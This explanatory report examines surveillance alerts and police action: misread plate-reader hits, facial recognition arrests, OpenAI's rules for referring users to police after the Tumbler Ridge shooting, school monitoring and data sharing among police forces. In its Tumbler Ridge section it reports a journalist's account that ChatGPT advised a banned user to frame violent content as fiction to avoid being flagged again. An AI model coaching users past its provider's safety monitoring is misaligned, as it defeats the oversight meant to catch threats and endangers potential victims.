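The photograph was too dark and blurred to read. The officers in the camera car already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the number to colleagues and asked a dispatcher to check it. The dispatcher correctly said that 5SOW750 was wanted and belonged to a grey GMC truck, but this could not reveal the misreading because the dispatcher was checking the wrong number.

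A sergeant then saw Green drive past and noticed that the first three characters matched. He asked the officers in the camera car to describe the vehicle, was told it was a burgundy Lexus, and followed her while he waited for backup, at one point stopping directly behind her at a red light. He never read the whole plate, although nothing blocked his view, and later admitted that reading it would have removed his grounds for stopping her.

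At least four officers pointed guns at Green, who said one of the guns was a shotgun. The sergeant handcuffed her while she knelt, and officers searched her and the car before anyone ran her actual plate number. She estimated that the stop lasted up to 20 minutes.

San Francisco police knew that plate readers made mistakes and trained officers to check both the plate and the database before a stop, but the force had no rule about who should make these checks when one officer received the alert and another made the stop. The sergeant who made the stop assumed that the officers in the camera car had checked the plate because nobody had said otherwise.

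The officer also knew that the wanted plate belonged to a truck. That mismatch might have made him doubt the alert, but the police argued in court that it could mean someone had put stolen plates on the Lexus. Officers can explain away almost any discrepancy like this, and the explanation makes the driver seem more suspicious.

### Misread plates, outdated lists and the wrong vehicle

Some alerts are wrong even when the camera reads the plate correctly. On 2 August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, surrounded a parked car with Brittney Gilliam and four girls from her family inside, including her six-year-old daughter. A police system had reported the car stolen, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number, as Slevin (2024) reports in *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police*.

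Officers kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes, made the girls lie face down and handcuffed some of them. They removed the handcuffs after eight and a half minutes, when they realised the car was not stolen. The family's lawsuit said Gilliam had repeatedly asked to show officers her registration, according to Atlanta Black Star. The city later settled for $1.9 million.

Prosecutors found no evidence that the officers had committed a crime, partly because the officers had followed their training for stopping a suspected stolen vehicle. But they also called the incident "unacceptable and preventable". Both conclusions are reasonable if the training covered how to approach a dangerous driver but did not ensure that officers first compared the vehicle with the record.

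Police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint twice in one week in August 2026 because an outdated watchlist alert linked her car to a homicide in Milwaukee. Milwaukee police said somebody should have deleted the alert days earlier, according to Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*. Flock Safety, whose camera flagged the car, supplies plate readers to thousands of American communities.

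A different check is needed for each kind of mistake:

| Mistake | Example | Does reading the plate reveal it? | What else could reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread plate | San Francisco, 2009 | Yes | Comparing the car with the vehicle on record |
| Same number in another state | Aurora, 2020 | Only if the officer also compares the state | Comparing the state and vehicle type |
| Outdated watchlist | Milwaukee, 2026 | No | Asking the force that made the entry |

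A police force that only tells officers to "confirm the plate" therefore protects drivers from the first mistake but not necessarily the other two. Looking up the number again may not help if the list is outdated, because the officer could find the same old entry.

Even the simplest check, comparing the plate with the alert, sometimes fails. In February 2026, police in Sherwood, Arkansas, handcuffed a couple at gunpoint, with their six-week-old baby in the back seat, after a Flock camera misread their plate. Carscoops reported that the officer had not noticed the error. In Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and a police dog attacked the driver, Brandon Upchurch, during the resulting stop. He received a $35,000 settlement, according to da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*.

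Some systems can also match cars by make, model and other visible features. Ban the Cams' *When Flock Cameras Become Judge and Jury* (2026), an article by a campaign against the cameras, says a San Diego man named Parra spent nearly a month in jail over an attempted carjacking. The system had recorded his car five miles away 23 seconds after the crime, so he would have had to drive at about 780 miles an hour to have committed it. If the account is right, the record that made him a suspect also showed that he was too far away to have done it.

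### What US law requires before a stop or an arrest

American police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, which means specific facts that point to a crime rather than a hunch. An arrest requires probable cause, a stronger case that this person has committed a crime. Courts do not define either standard as a percentage, so no score from a machine automatically meets it.

The police in Green's case did not dispute that an unconfirmed plate-reader hit was not enough on its own to justify a stop, and their training required officers to confirm it. But the case does not set a national rule. EFF (2018), a digital rights group, lists a 2013 Georgia ruling, *Hernandez-Lopez v. State*, which held that a hit showing an outstanding warrant did provide reasonable suspicion.

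Officers may generally rely on what colleagues tell them. If the camera-car officer had said he had checked the plate, the sergeant could reasonably have believed him, even if the officer had made a mistake. But the officer did not say whether he had checked it, and the appeal court held that a jury should decide whether the sergeant could treat that silence as confirmation. The court did not rule that the stop was illegal.

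The court also considered whether the police had gone beyond a stop, since using guns and handcuffs can turn a stop into an arrest, which needs stronger justification. Sessions lists four circumstances in which the court had accepted such force during a stop: the suspect resists or seems likely to flee or become dangerous, police have information that the suspect is armed, a violent crime has just happened, or one may be about to happen. None applied to Green, who had cooperated throughout. The court therefore let a jury decide whether the police had arrested her unlawfully and used excessive force.

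The officers in Baltimore County may have a stronger defence because they had received a report of a weapon. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled that an anonymous tip about a gun was not enough to stop and frisk someone, but this report came from a school principal. The appeal court's four circumstances are also not binding in Maryland. The Baltimore County case shows that forceful treatment can be easier to justify when officers are not told about doubts over an alert. They would have had much less reason to draw their guns if they had known that three people had cancelled it.

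When police arrest someone because of an outdated record, the criminal courts may offer that person little help. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn months earlier but left in its database. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the drugs and gun officers found on him, because the record-keeping error was an isolated case of negligence. The ruling gives police less reason to keep their lists up to date than they would have if courts excluded evidence found through such mistakes.

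### Arrests after facial recognition searches

A driver can often clear up a plate-reader mistake within minutes by showing the car's registration, but a person whom police wrongly identify from a photograph may have to prove that they were somewhere else weeks or months earlier.

In January 2025, the Washington Post reported on 23 American police departments with detailed records of their use of facial recognition. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after the software identified them, without finding independent evidence that linked them to the crime. The newspaper also counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. Police could have ruled out most of those suspects with ordinary detective work, such as checking alibis.

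In 15 of the 23 departments, officers skipped the necessary work at least once. The figure does not measure how often they did so, and departments that keep detailed records may not be typical, but it shows that the practice was not limited to one department.

Most of the known wrongful arrests began with a database search rather than a live alert. The detectives had time to look for other evidence because they did not have to decide within seconds whether to let a suspect disappear into a crowd.

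Later cases follow the same pattern. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams after a facial recognition search, though he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. His phone's location data showed that he was miles away at the time of the crime. According to news reports in March 2026, Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota, until her bank records showed that she had been at home.

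Police sometimes had a second piece of evidence, but it was less independent than it looked. The victim in Williams's case picked him out of a set of photographs. Facial recognition software finds people who resemble the culprit, so a witness who sees one of them beside less similar faces may well choose the same wrong person because of that resemblance. A fingerprint, phone location or payment record is much more useful because it doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like.

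Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a security contractor who had only watched the shop's video picked him out of a photo line-up. Under a 2024 settlement over the arrest, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.

### The arrests that alerts make possible

Police argue that critics who focus on the innocent people officers stop overlook the dangerous people they would otherwise miss. Live facial recognition led to nearly a thousand arrests in London in 2024–25. In January 2025, cameras flagged David Cheneler, a convicted sex offender whom officers might not have noticed without the alert. Officers found him with a six-year-old girl, although a court order barred him from being alone with young children, and he later went to prison.

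The figures for other systems are weaker. Police use plate readers to find stolen cars and missing people, but successes are often reported as individual stories, without the number of alerts it took to produce them. Flock claimed in 2024 that its technology helped solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. One of the academics who oversaw the study behind this claim later told the news site 404 Media that he had concerns about it. Baltimore County officials said that Omnilert had helped prevent "bad outcomes" but published no figures.

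These successes are a good reason to have alerts, but not to skip a check when there is time for one. The San Francisco sergeant waited for backup, Gilliam's car was parked, and in Baltimore County the reviewers had finished before anyone called the precinct. A check would not have given a dangerous person much more time to escape in any of these cases. Insisting on a check is harder when a suspected gunman is walking into a school, because people could die during a two-minute delay. In that case, police could set off at once and check on the way, as long as someone can tell them to stand down.

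### Why nobody knows how often alerts lead to wrongful stops

Nobody appears to have published a count of wrongful stops per alert for American plate readers. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* describes more than a dozen verified cases of wrongful stops and misuse. The Institute for Justice, a law firm critical of the cameras, describes a larger collection of stops in *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). It also lists more than 200 incidents in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), but these include cases of officers using the systems to stalk romantic partners.

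Such lists prove that the problem recurs, but not how common it is. Which cases they include also depends on who complains and who attracts attention. In July 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded a Range Rover that a plate reader had wrongly marked as stolen. The driver was a car reviewer on a test drive (Hoggard, 2026, *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*). If a driver has no audience and officers release them after five minutes, the stop might never be counted.

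The cameras' error rate is not enough to work out what share of alerts are wrong. Green's lawyer said that plate readers could be wrong up to 8% of the time, according to ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*. But most misread plates cause no alert, because the wrong number is not on the watchlist. If cameras misread 8% of a million plates, and one in 10,000 of the wrong numbers happens to be on the list, they produce eight false alerts. Those are half of all alerts if the cameras also produce eight correct ones, but only 1% if they produce 792 correct ones.

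The number of wrongful stops depends on how many false alerts officers catch before they stop the vehicle. To calculate that number, police would have to record every alert, whether anyone checked the plate and vehicle against it, whether a stop followed, and what the officers found.

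## When a company or school must decide whether to tell the police

Some alerts start outside the police, in a company or school that monitors what people write. The police hear about such an alert only if somebody there passes it on. The person who decides has no patrol to send and little control over what the police do next. They also have no check equivalent to rereading a number plate, because a message about a shooting can be a plan, a joke, a story or a plea for help, and its writer may not have decided yet which it is.

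### How a chatbot conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company behind ChatGPT decides whether to tell the police about a user. Automated systems scan what users write and flag possible violations of the company's rules. Trained reviewers then read the flagged messages with the surrounding conversation and look at how the user has behaved over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

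OpenAI therefore has a much lower threshold for banning a user than for telling the police, and it does not report most of the users it bans for violence.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, over conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. The user opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, the user killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before dying by suicide.

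OpenAI confirmed in February that it had banned the account, Futurism reported. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

OpenAI said the conversations had not met its threshold for referral, which at the time required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The attack came eight months after the ban, which few people would call imminent, so OpenAI could have applied its rule correctly and still told nobody. Imminence is a sensible test for sending a patrol, which is only useful if something is about to happen, but it is a worse test for a referral, because detectives can spend weeks finding out whether a person has guns.

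What happened inside the company is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated the account and that some wanted to tell the police. According to a summary by Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing the families, the lawsuits allege that a specialist safety team concluded that the user posed a credible and specific threat to real people and urged the company's leaders to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the leaders overruled it. The first suits also allege that OpenAI's motive was to avoid having to contact the police every time its safety team found a user planning violence, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada School Shooting Victims* (2026).

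Suits filed in September also allege that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that investigators reported to him. Kwon's denial leaves open whether somebody else overruled the safety team.

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California. They want the company to pay for the emergency response, health care and a replacement school, and they want a court order changing how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. The suit adds little independent support for the families' version, because it relies on the Wall Street Journal's reporting and on whistleblowers (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler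 Ridge Shooting*). Its eight legal claims also match the first eight in one of the families' suits word for word (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province had not seen the conversations when it sued because OpenAI had refused to share them, according to the province's attorney general (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, has read large parts of both accounts. In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), he says they were far more extensive and disturbing than the public had known. He says the user told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot explained why it had happened and suggested presenting violent content as fiction to avoid another flag. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account,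 but the company did not answer. If they had not, a lower threshold for referral could have helped only in June 2025, when staff were looking at the first account. Banning the user had also made the later conversations harder to connect with the earlier ones.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The RCMP had already visited the home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which later went back to their owner. Officers could have combined OpenAI's warning with this history, which OpenAI did not have. But knowing the history had not been enough for them to prevent the attack.

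### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI loosened its criteria for telling the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to treat the risk as imminent and credible. OpenAI said that under the new rules it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return.

OpenAI said in a post on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or a little more than two a day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If that number has not fallen since, and each referral concerned a different person, OpenAI referred at most about one user in four million over the quarter.

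Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to an arrest or which countries received them. Without earlier figures, readers cannot tell how far the new criteria raised the number of referrals. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these numbers.

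The same post describes some responses short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. A parent can look in a bedroom or lock up a gun without giving the child a police record. But the alert only reaches parents with linked accounts, and a parent may be the intended victim.

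### When the police are told

OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news reports of two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida, probably that of a 25-year-old former financial analyst who told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He received eight years' probation, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. His threat would probably have met the old threshold too, because it had a named victim and a deadline.

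The other case is harder to judge. A 36-year-old Brazilian farmer wrote to ChatGPT for almost two months about killing people, including his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him on 19 June 2026, one day before they believed he meant to act. Police found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances, according to a BBC report republished as InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026). He spent 54 days in custody. By late September, prosecutors had not charged him, although the investigation was continuing. His lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot.

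A Brazilian police chief said officers had confirmed everything the platform reported. But the noose points more clearly to suicide than to murder, and investigators were still trying to establish whether the man had approached a hired killer, as he had told ChatGPT. In one message he said he wanted to understand where his desire to kill came from, which a therapist might read as a request for help and a detective as a confession.

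OpenAI gave the investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, and would not tell the BBC why. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, argued that the police needed the whole exchange to see whether the chatbot had steered the conversation. The replies could help either side, by showing that the man was answering leading questions or that he kept returning to murder while the chatbot tried to change the subject.

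An elite French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg on 3 April 2026 after he asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The warning came from the FBI. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing beyond asking questions, according to Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and doctors then hospitalised him against his will. The warning may still have been reasonable, since he could have been dangerous to himself or others. But a doctor and two local officers might have achieved the same result.

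### Monitoring pupils

Schools must also decide whether to tell the police, but about people they know. Gaggle, one of several American companies that sell monitoring software to schools, scans what pupils write and store in their school accounts, and its staff review flagged items before alerting the school. Unlike OpenAI, a head teacher can then ask the pupil what they meant.

The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that police in Tennessee had arrested a 13-year-old girl over a message flagged by Gaggle's surveillance software. Her friends had teased her by calling her Mexican, and when one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Police arrested her the same morning. Her family says officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her mother called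 the message wrong and stupid but said the context showed it was no threat. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school should have treated it as a "teachable moment".

A law Tennessee passed in 2023 had left the school little discretion, because it required schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately. The requirement protects a school from the accusation OpenAI now faces, that it knew and said nothing. It also meant that an officer who had never met the girl made the decision, instead of a teacher who could have asked about the joke.

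The Associated Press obtained figures from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle's software flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. In one case, the software flagged art students' photographs as nudity and removed them, and staff called the students in. Some students had copies, which showed no nudity.

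The other third, perhaps 400 incidents, is much more than police get from most of the systems described so far, and some may have involved children in serious trouble. But an incident could be more than a "non-issue" without anyone being in danger. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. Supporters can argue that these children might otherwise have died, while critics can object that the authorities took them away against their will. Judging between these views requires information about how the children fared afterwards. RAND, a research organisation, reviewed this kind of software in 2023 and found little evidence about either its accuracy or its benefits.

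Police contact resulting from school monitoring is widespread. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, 44% of teachers at schools with monitoring software said police had contacted at least one student because of it. Several teachers may have been thinking of the same student, so the figure doesn't measure how often an alert leads to police contact.

### When every report must be passed on

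American law leaves companies much less discretion over child sexual abuse material. A company that finds apparent abuse images on its service must report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that reviews reports and sends them to the police through its CyberTipline. The law does not require companies to search for such images, but most large platforms do.

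OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports between January and June 2026, up from 75,027 in the same months of 2025, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The 2026 rate is about 300 times OpenAI's rate of referrals for violence, partly because possessing such an image is already a crime, so a reviewer who recognises one does not have to predict what the user will do. The totals are not a count of offenders, because OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image and that the figures include follow-up reports.

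The police cannot investigate every report they receive. Researchers at Stanford University interviewed investigators, platform staff and NCMEC employees for a 2024 study and found that officers struggled to tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger. Two reports could look almost identical even when one concerned someone who had shared an old image in outrage and the other concerned someone who was abusing a child. Platforms often left out details that would have distinguished them.

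In February 2026, the Guardian reported that American child abuse investigators were receiving large numbers of useless tips from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and blamed its automated moderation. One investigator testified in a New Mexico trial that many were "junk". Meta defended its cooperation with the police. In January 2026, Bloomberg had reported that NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had scanned data it collected to train AI. NCMEC said Amazon did not include where the images came from, so police could not act on the reports. Amazon said it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little.

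The law encourages companies to report doubtful cases, because they can face a large fine for failing to report but usually face no penalty for a report that proves useless. The lack of a human check can also slow the police down. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeal court ruled that officers needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeal courts have disagreed, but in the states that the ruling covers, a few seconds of review by a company employee can spare investigators from needing a warrant to open the images.

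Some companies are now trying to help with the workload their reports create. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced support for investigators and a new detection tool, which will presumably produce more reports as other companies adopt it.

### Where to set the threshold

The case for telling the police sooner is that they can find out things a company cannot. A reviewer in California sees only the conversation, while a local officer can check whether the user has a criminal record or a gun, or has frightened the neighbours. Weak evidence from several sources can amount to a strong warning, but only if somebody combines it.

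The first argument against referral is again the base-rate problem, because attackers are rare. Suppose a company bans 10,000 users a year for violent conversations and ten of them will go on to attack someone. If it refers them all to the police, 999 of every 1,000 referrals will concern someone who was never going to attack anyone. Investigating every referral for ten hours would take about 100,000 hours, or a year's work for some 60 officers. Police could handle that workload if it were spread over several countries, so their limited capacity is a weak objection at this scale. It would become a strong one if referrals for violence approached the volume of child abuse reports.

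The harm to the other 9,990 people matters more, and it depends on what the police do. By the dispatch rule, a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a massacre can easily justify a records check and perhaps a conversation on the doorstep, but hardly an armed raid or 54 days in a cell. A company could therefore refer more people with less harm if it said plainly how weak the evidence was and the police adjusted their response. However, in the Baltimore County case, officers drew their guns over an alert that reviewers had already cancelled, which gives reason to doubt that such caveats would reach the officers who respond.

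Privacy is a separate objection, because even when a visit is harmless, the police learn what someone wrote in a conversation they thought was private. Fernandes warned that anyone could be investigated simply because an AI had interpreted their words in a certain way. Human review reduces that risk, but a stranger then reads the conversation.

People may also stop asking for help. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 58% of students whose schools monitored them said they did not share their true thoughts online because of it. Somebody troubled by violent thoughts might likewise avoid a chatbot that could call the police, and then nobody could try to dissuade them. There is little direct evidence of this for chatbots, and people do tell therapists about violent thoughts despite the limits on confidentiality. A determined attacker can more easily avoid company monitoring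 by running an open model on a private computer.

OpenAI already treats suicide differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That distinction is difficult to apply in the Brazilian and French cases, since both men may have been a danger to themselves as well as to others.

### Is there a duty to warn?

American law generally allows a company to warn the police about a threat to life but does not oblige it to. OpenAI's policy on government requests, for example, permits it to disclose user data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI (2026)). The plaintiffs in the lawsuits argue that a company must sometimes report such a threat.

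The main precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, decided by California's Supreme Court in 1976. A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court held that people normally have no duty to protect others from a third person, but that a therapist's special relationship with a patient creates one. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, and the court found that telling the police had not been enough in this case.

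No court has yet extended this duty to an AI company. The plaintiffs can argue that people confide in ChatGPT much as they do in a therapist, and that OpenAI employs people to assess whether users are dangerous. OpenAI could reply that a therapist knows a few dozen patients and is trained to assess them, whereas its staff see fragments of text from strangers. Both arguments are fair, but OpenAI's is weaker if, as the lawsuits allege, specialists had studied this user and reached a conclusion.

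Another obstacle is the victim's identity. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. The county released him without a warning and he killed one, but California's Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. The families' claim that the Tumbler Ridge user threatened specific, real people may therefore be crucial, and only the conversations can prove it. Patricia Peck, a Brazilian specialist in digital law, similarly thinks a legal duty can arise when there is a particular victim, the means to act and an immediate risk. OpenAI used to require almost the same details before making a referral but no longer does, so its policy now goes further than the duty she describes.

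Some of British Columbia's other claims could succeed even if this one fails. The province claims that OpenAI negligently gave ChatGPT back to a person it had already banned for violent misuse. That claim does not depend on any duty to call the police. The province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. Sharma notes that the province would have to show that the authorities or the public had relied on that undertaking.

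A ruling for the plaintiffs could change how closely companies monitor their users. If a company is liable only once a reviewer has read a conversation and recognised a threat, it can reduce its risk by employing fewer reviewers or promising less. If it is liable once it should have recognised the threat, it has a reason to monitor everyone and refer anything doubtful, as platforms already do with abuse images. A court could reduce both effects by asking whether the company followed a reasonable procedure rather than whether its prediction was right.

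OpenAI had not answered the substance of any Tumbler Ridge claim by late September 2026. It says the cases belong in British Columbia, where the law might differ. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to break confidentiality about a man who planned to kill sex workers, because the danger was clear, serious and imminent. The court did not decide whether the psychiatrist was required to do so.

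## Who can see the feed

OpenAI decides case by case which conversations to pass to the police. Organisations that share cameras or plate readers usually grant access in advance, by giving each other's staff accounts on the system. Those staff can then use the feed without asking each time. The feed here means the live or stored images, sounds and records, and the alerts made from them.

### Four kinds of access

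"Access" to a surveillance system can mean permission to watch the live feed, receive alerts, search stored records or add entries to the watchlist. An organisation can grant any of these without the others, and each allows a different kind of misuse.

| Permission | Who usually has it | What a careless or dishonest user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching live | Control-room operators, analysts in real-time crime centers | Follow someone from camera to camera, or look into a home |
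| Receiving alerts | Operators, dispatchers, sometimes patrol officers | Act without checking, or warn the person the police want |
| Searching stored records | Detectives and, with many plate readers, ordinary officers | Find out where a former partner has been |
| Adding to the watchlist | Selected officers, or whoever runs the system | Get a message whenever a former partner drives past a camera |

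Watching live takes time, which limits how many people one operator can follow. A search can cover weeks of someone's movements in seconds. A watchlist entry stays active after the user logs off, and it can lead other officers to stop the car without knowing that the entry is improper.

In August 2026, the Washington Post reported that at least 50 American officers had been accused, charged or convicted over using plate readers to spy on people, including girlfriends and ex-wives. The Post confirmed more than a dozen further cases within about a week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These counts include only cases that came to light, so the true number could be much higher.

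### Named officers in the French trial

The French trial of video analytics granted the four permissions separately. Civilian staff in Cannes could watch the town's cameras but not use the software's alerts. An August 2023 decree reserved the alerts for the national police, the gendarmerie, fire and rescue services, municipal police, and the security staff of SNCF and RATP. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the head of each service had to name and authorise every user individually, and users first had to be trained in data protection and in operating the software.

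The law allowed the software to work only in real time, so nobody could use it to search old footage for an offender. Operators could not choose what it detected either, because the decree fixed eight types of event. SNCF's operators needed someone from the interior ministry present to redraw a detection zone or switch off a camera that kept raising false alarms.

Cannes objected to the exclusion of its civilian camera staff. It argued that they knew the town and its cameras, had experience of watching screens and already held other authorisations, and that using them would free police officers for the streets. The committee replied that watching the screens is central to police work because it involves surveillance, can lead to the use of force and may produce evidence.

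The committee's argument applies better to dispatch than to verification. A trained civilian can see that an "intruder" is a security guard. So a town could let civilians dismiss obvious false alarms while an officer confirms anything that needs a response. But a civilian who wrongly dismisses an alert has also made a decision for the police, so the town would still need to check some dismissals.

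Some authorised users wanted to do more with the software. One RATP employee would have liked it to find unlicensed street vendors, and SNCF operators suggested searching automatically for people in real time. Each idea might help somebody do their job, so a limit that users can change themselves is unlikely to last.

French rules on plate readers have loosened, and they now restrict access to records of drivers' movements less tightly than access to crowd-density alerts. La Quadrature du Net reports that the 2026 Ripost law extends the storage of plate records to a year and allows officials to consult them outside a judicial investigation. The law also makes it easier to obtain data from city and car-park cameras, and lets the intelligence services analyse drivers' journeys with algorithms. Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) describes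 this analysis as in effect a new intelligence technique.

### How police forces share plate records

Flock Safety's American customers own the records from their plate readers and choose who else may search them. According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a police force can share them with one other force, every force within a certain distance (such as ten miles), its whole state, or nobody.

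A police force that uses Flock's cameras can join National Lookup, which lets officers search the cameras of every participating force in the country. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, Flock told Senator Ron Wyden that three-quarters of its police customers had joined. A town that joins to find its own stolen cars also lets officers in thousands of other places look up its residents. National Lookup accepts only complete plate numbers, so officers cannot browse through everyone who passed a camera, but an officer who knows a former partner's plate can still search for it.

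Police forces can also share watchlists. Plate readers generally check cars against national and state lists, such as the FBI's list of stolen vehicles, and against lists that local forces make. Sharing a list reveals less than sharing stored records, because the other force learns about a car only when it is listed and passes a camera. But sharing a list also shares its mistakes, such as the outdated Milwaukee entry that led police to stop Amber Newell twice.

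Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says the system checks both the plate and the issuing state against the watchlist and discards doubtful readings before sending an alert. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) reports fewer than nine human-reported errors per million alerts. An outdated watchlist entry would still pass both checks, and the figure excludes errors that officers discover at the roadside but never report.

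### When the settings fail

Sharing settings protect a town only if they work as its police expect. In early 2026, officials in Mountain View, California, found that Flock had turned on nationwide search without their police department's permission. Users included the federal firearms agency and Air Force bases, according to Ban the Cams' *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data* (2026). Statewide search had also opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to other Californian agencies. More than 250 agencies had access over more than a year, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) reports. The police chief switched off all 30 cameras on 2 February, and the city council voted to end the contract three weeks later.

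California bars its police from sharing plate records across state lines. Flock disabled National Lookup for Californian agencies in March 2025, and that June it stopped agencies in other states from setting up new sharing links with them. In a letter to Californian agencies, Flock Safety (2026) acknowledged that some out-of-state sharing had occurred earlier. In an August 2025 statement (Flock Safety, 2025), Langley said the company would stop adding federal users to statewide or nationwide search and would clearly label them as federal.

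Flock announced broader changes in August 2026. A city can now choose which offences outside agencies may search its cameras for, so it could allow searches for stolen cars but block those tied to immigration (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). Flock also cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven, though existing customers keep the period they had. Langley says over 90% of searches without a full plate are done within a week. For the rest, a new "Evidence Mode" will let detectives preserve records for an active investigation.

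The ACLU (2026) called the shorter retention period a possible step forward but warned that Evidence Mode could preserve far more than evidence if it kept all the data an officer searched. Except for data kept in that mode, deletion is a stronger protection than an offence filter, because nobody can misuse a deleted record, while the filter works only if officers honestly state what they are investigating.

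### The case for sharing

Suspects, stolen cars and missing people move beyond the area that a single police force covers. Flock Safety cites a joint investigation by federal agents and police in Taylor, Michigan, into an online child sex trafficking ring, which led to seven arrests. It also cites a case in which the FBI and local police used its cameras to find suspects in a $12 million jewellery robbery in Denver.

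Langley says the cameras detected over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026. The National Insurance Crime Bureau, an industry body, counted about 850,000 vehicle thefts in the United States in 2024, or about 70,000 a month. If the theft rate has stayed similar and each detection was of a different car, Flock's cameras detected a substantial share of the stolen cars. Langley does not say how many cars the police recovered or how many detections depended on another agency's data. The second figure would measure the benefit of sharing.

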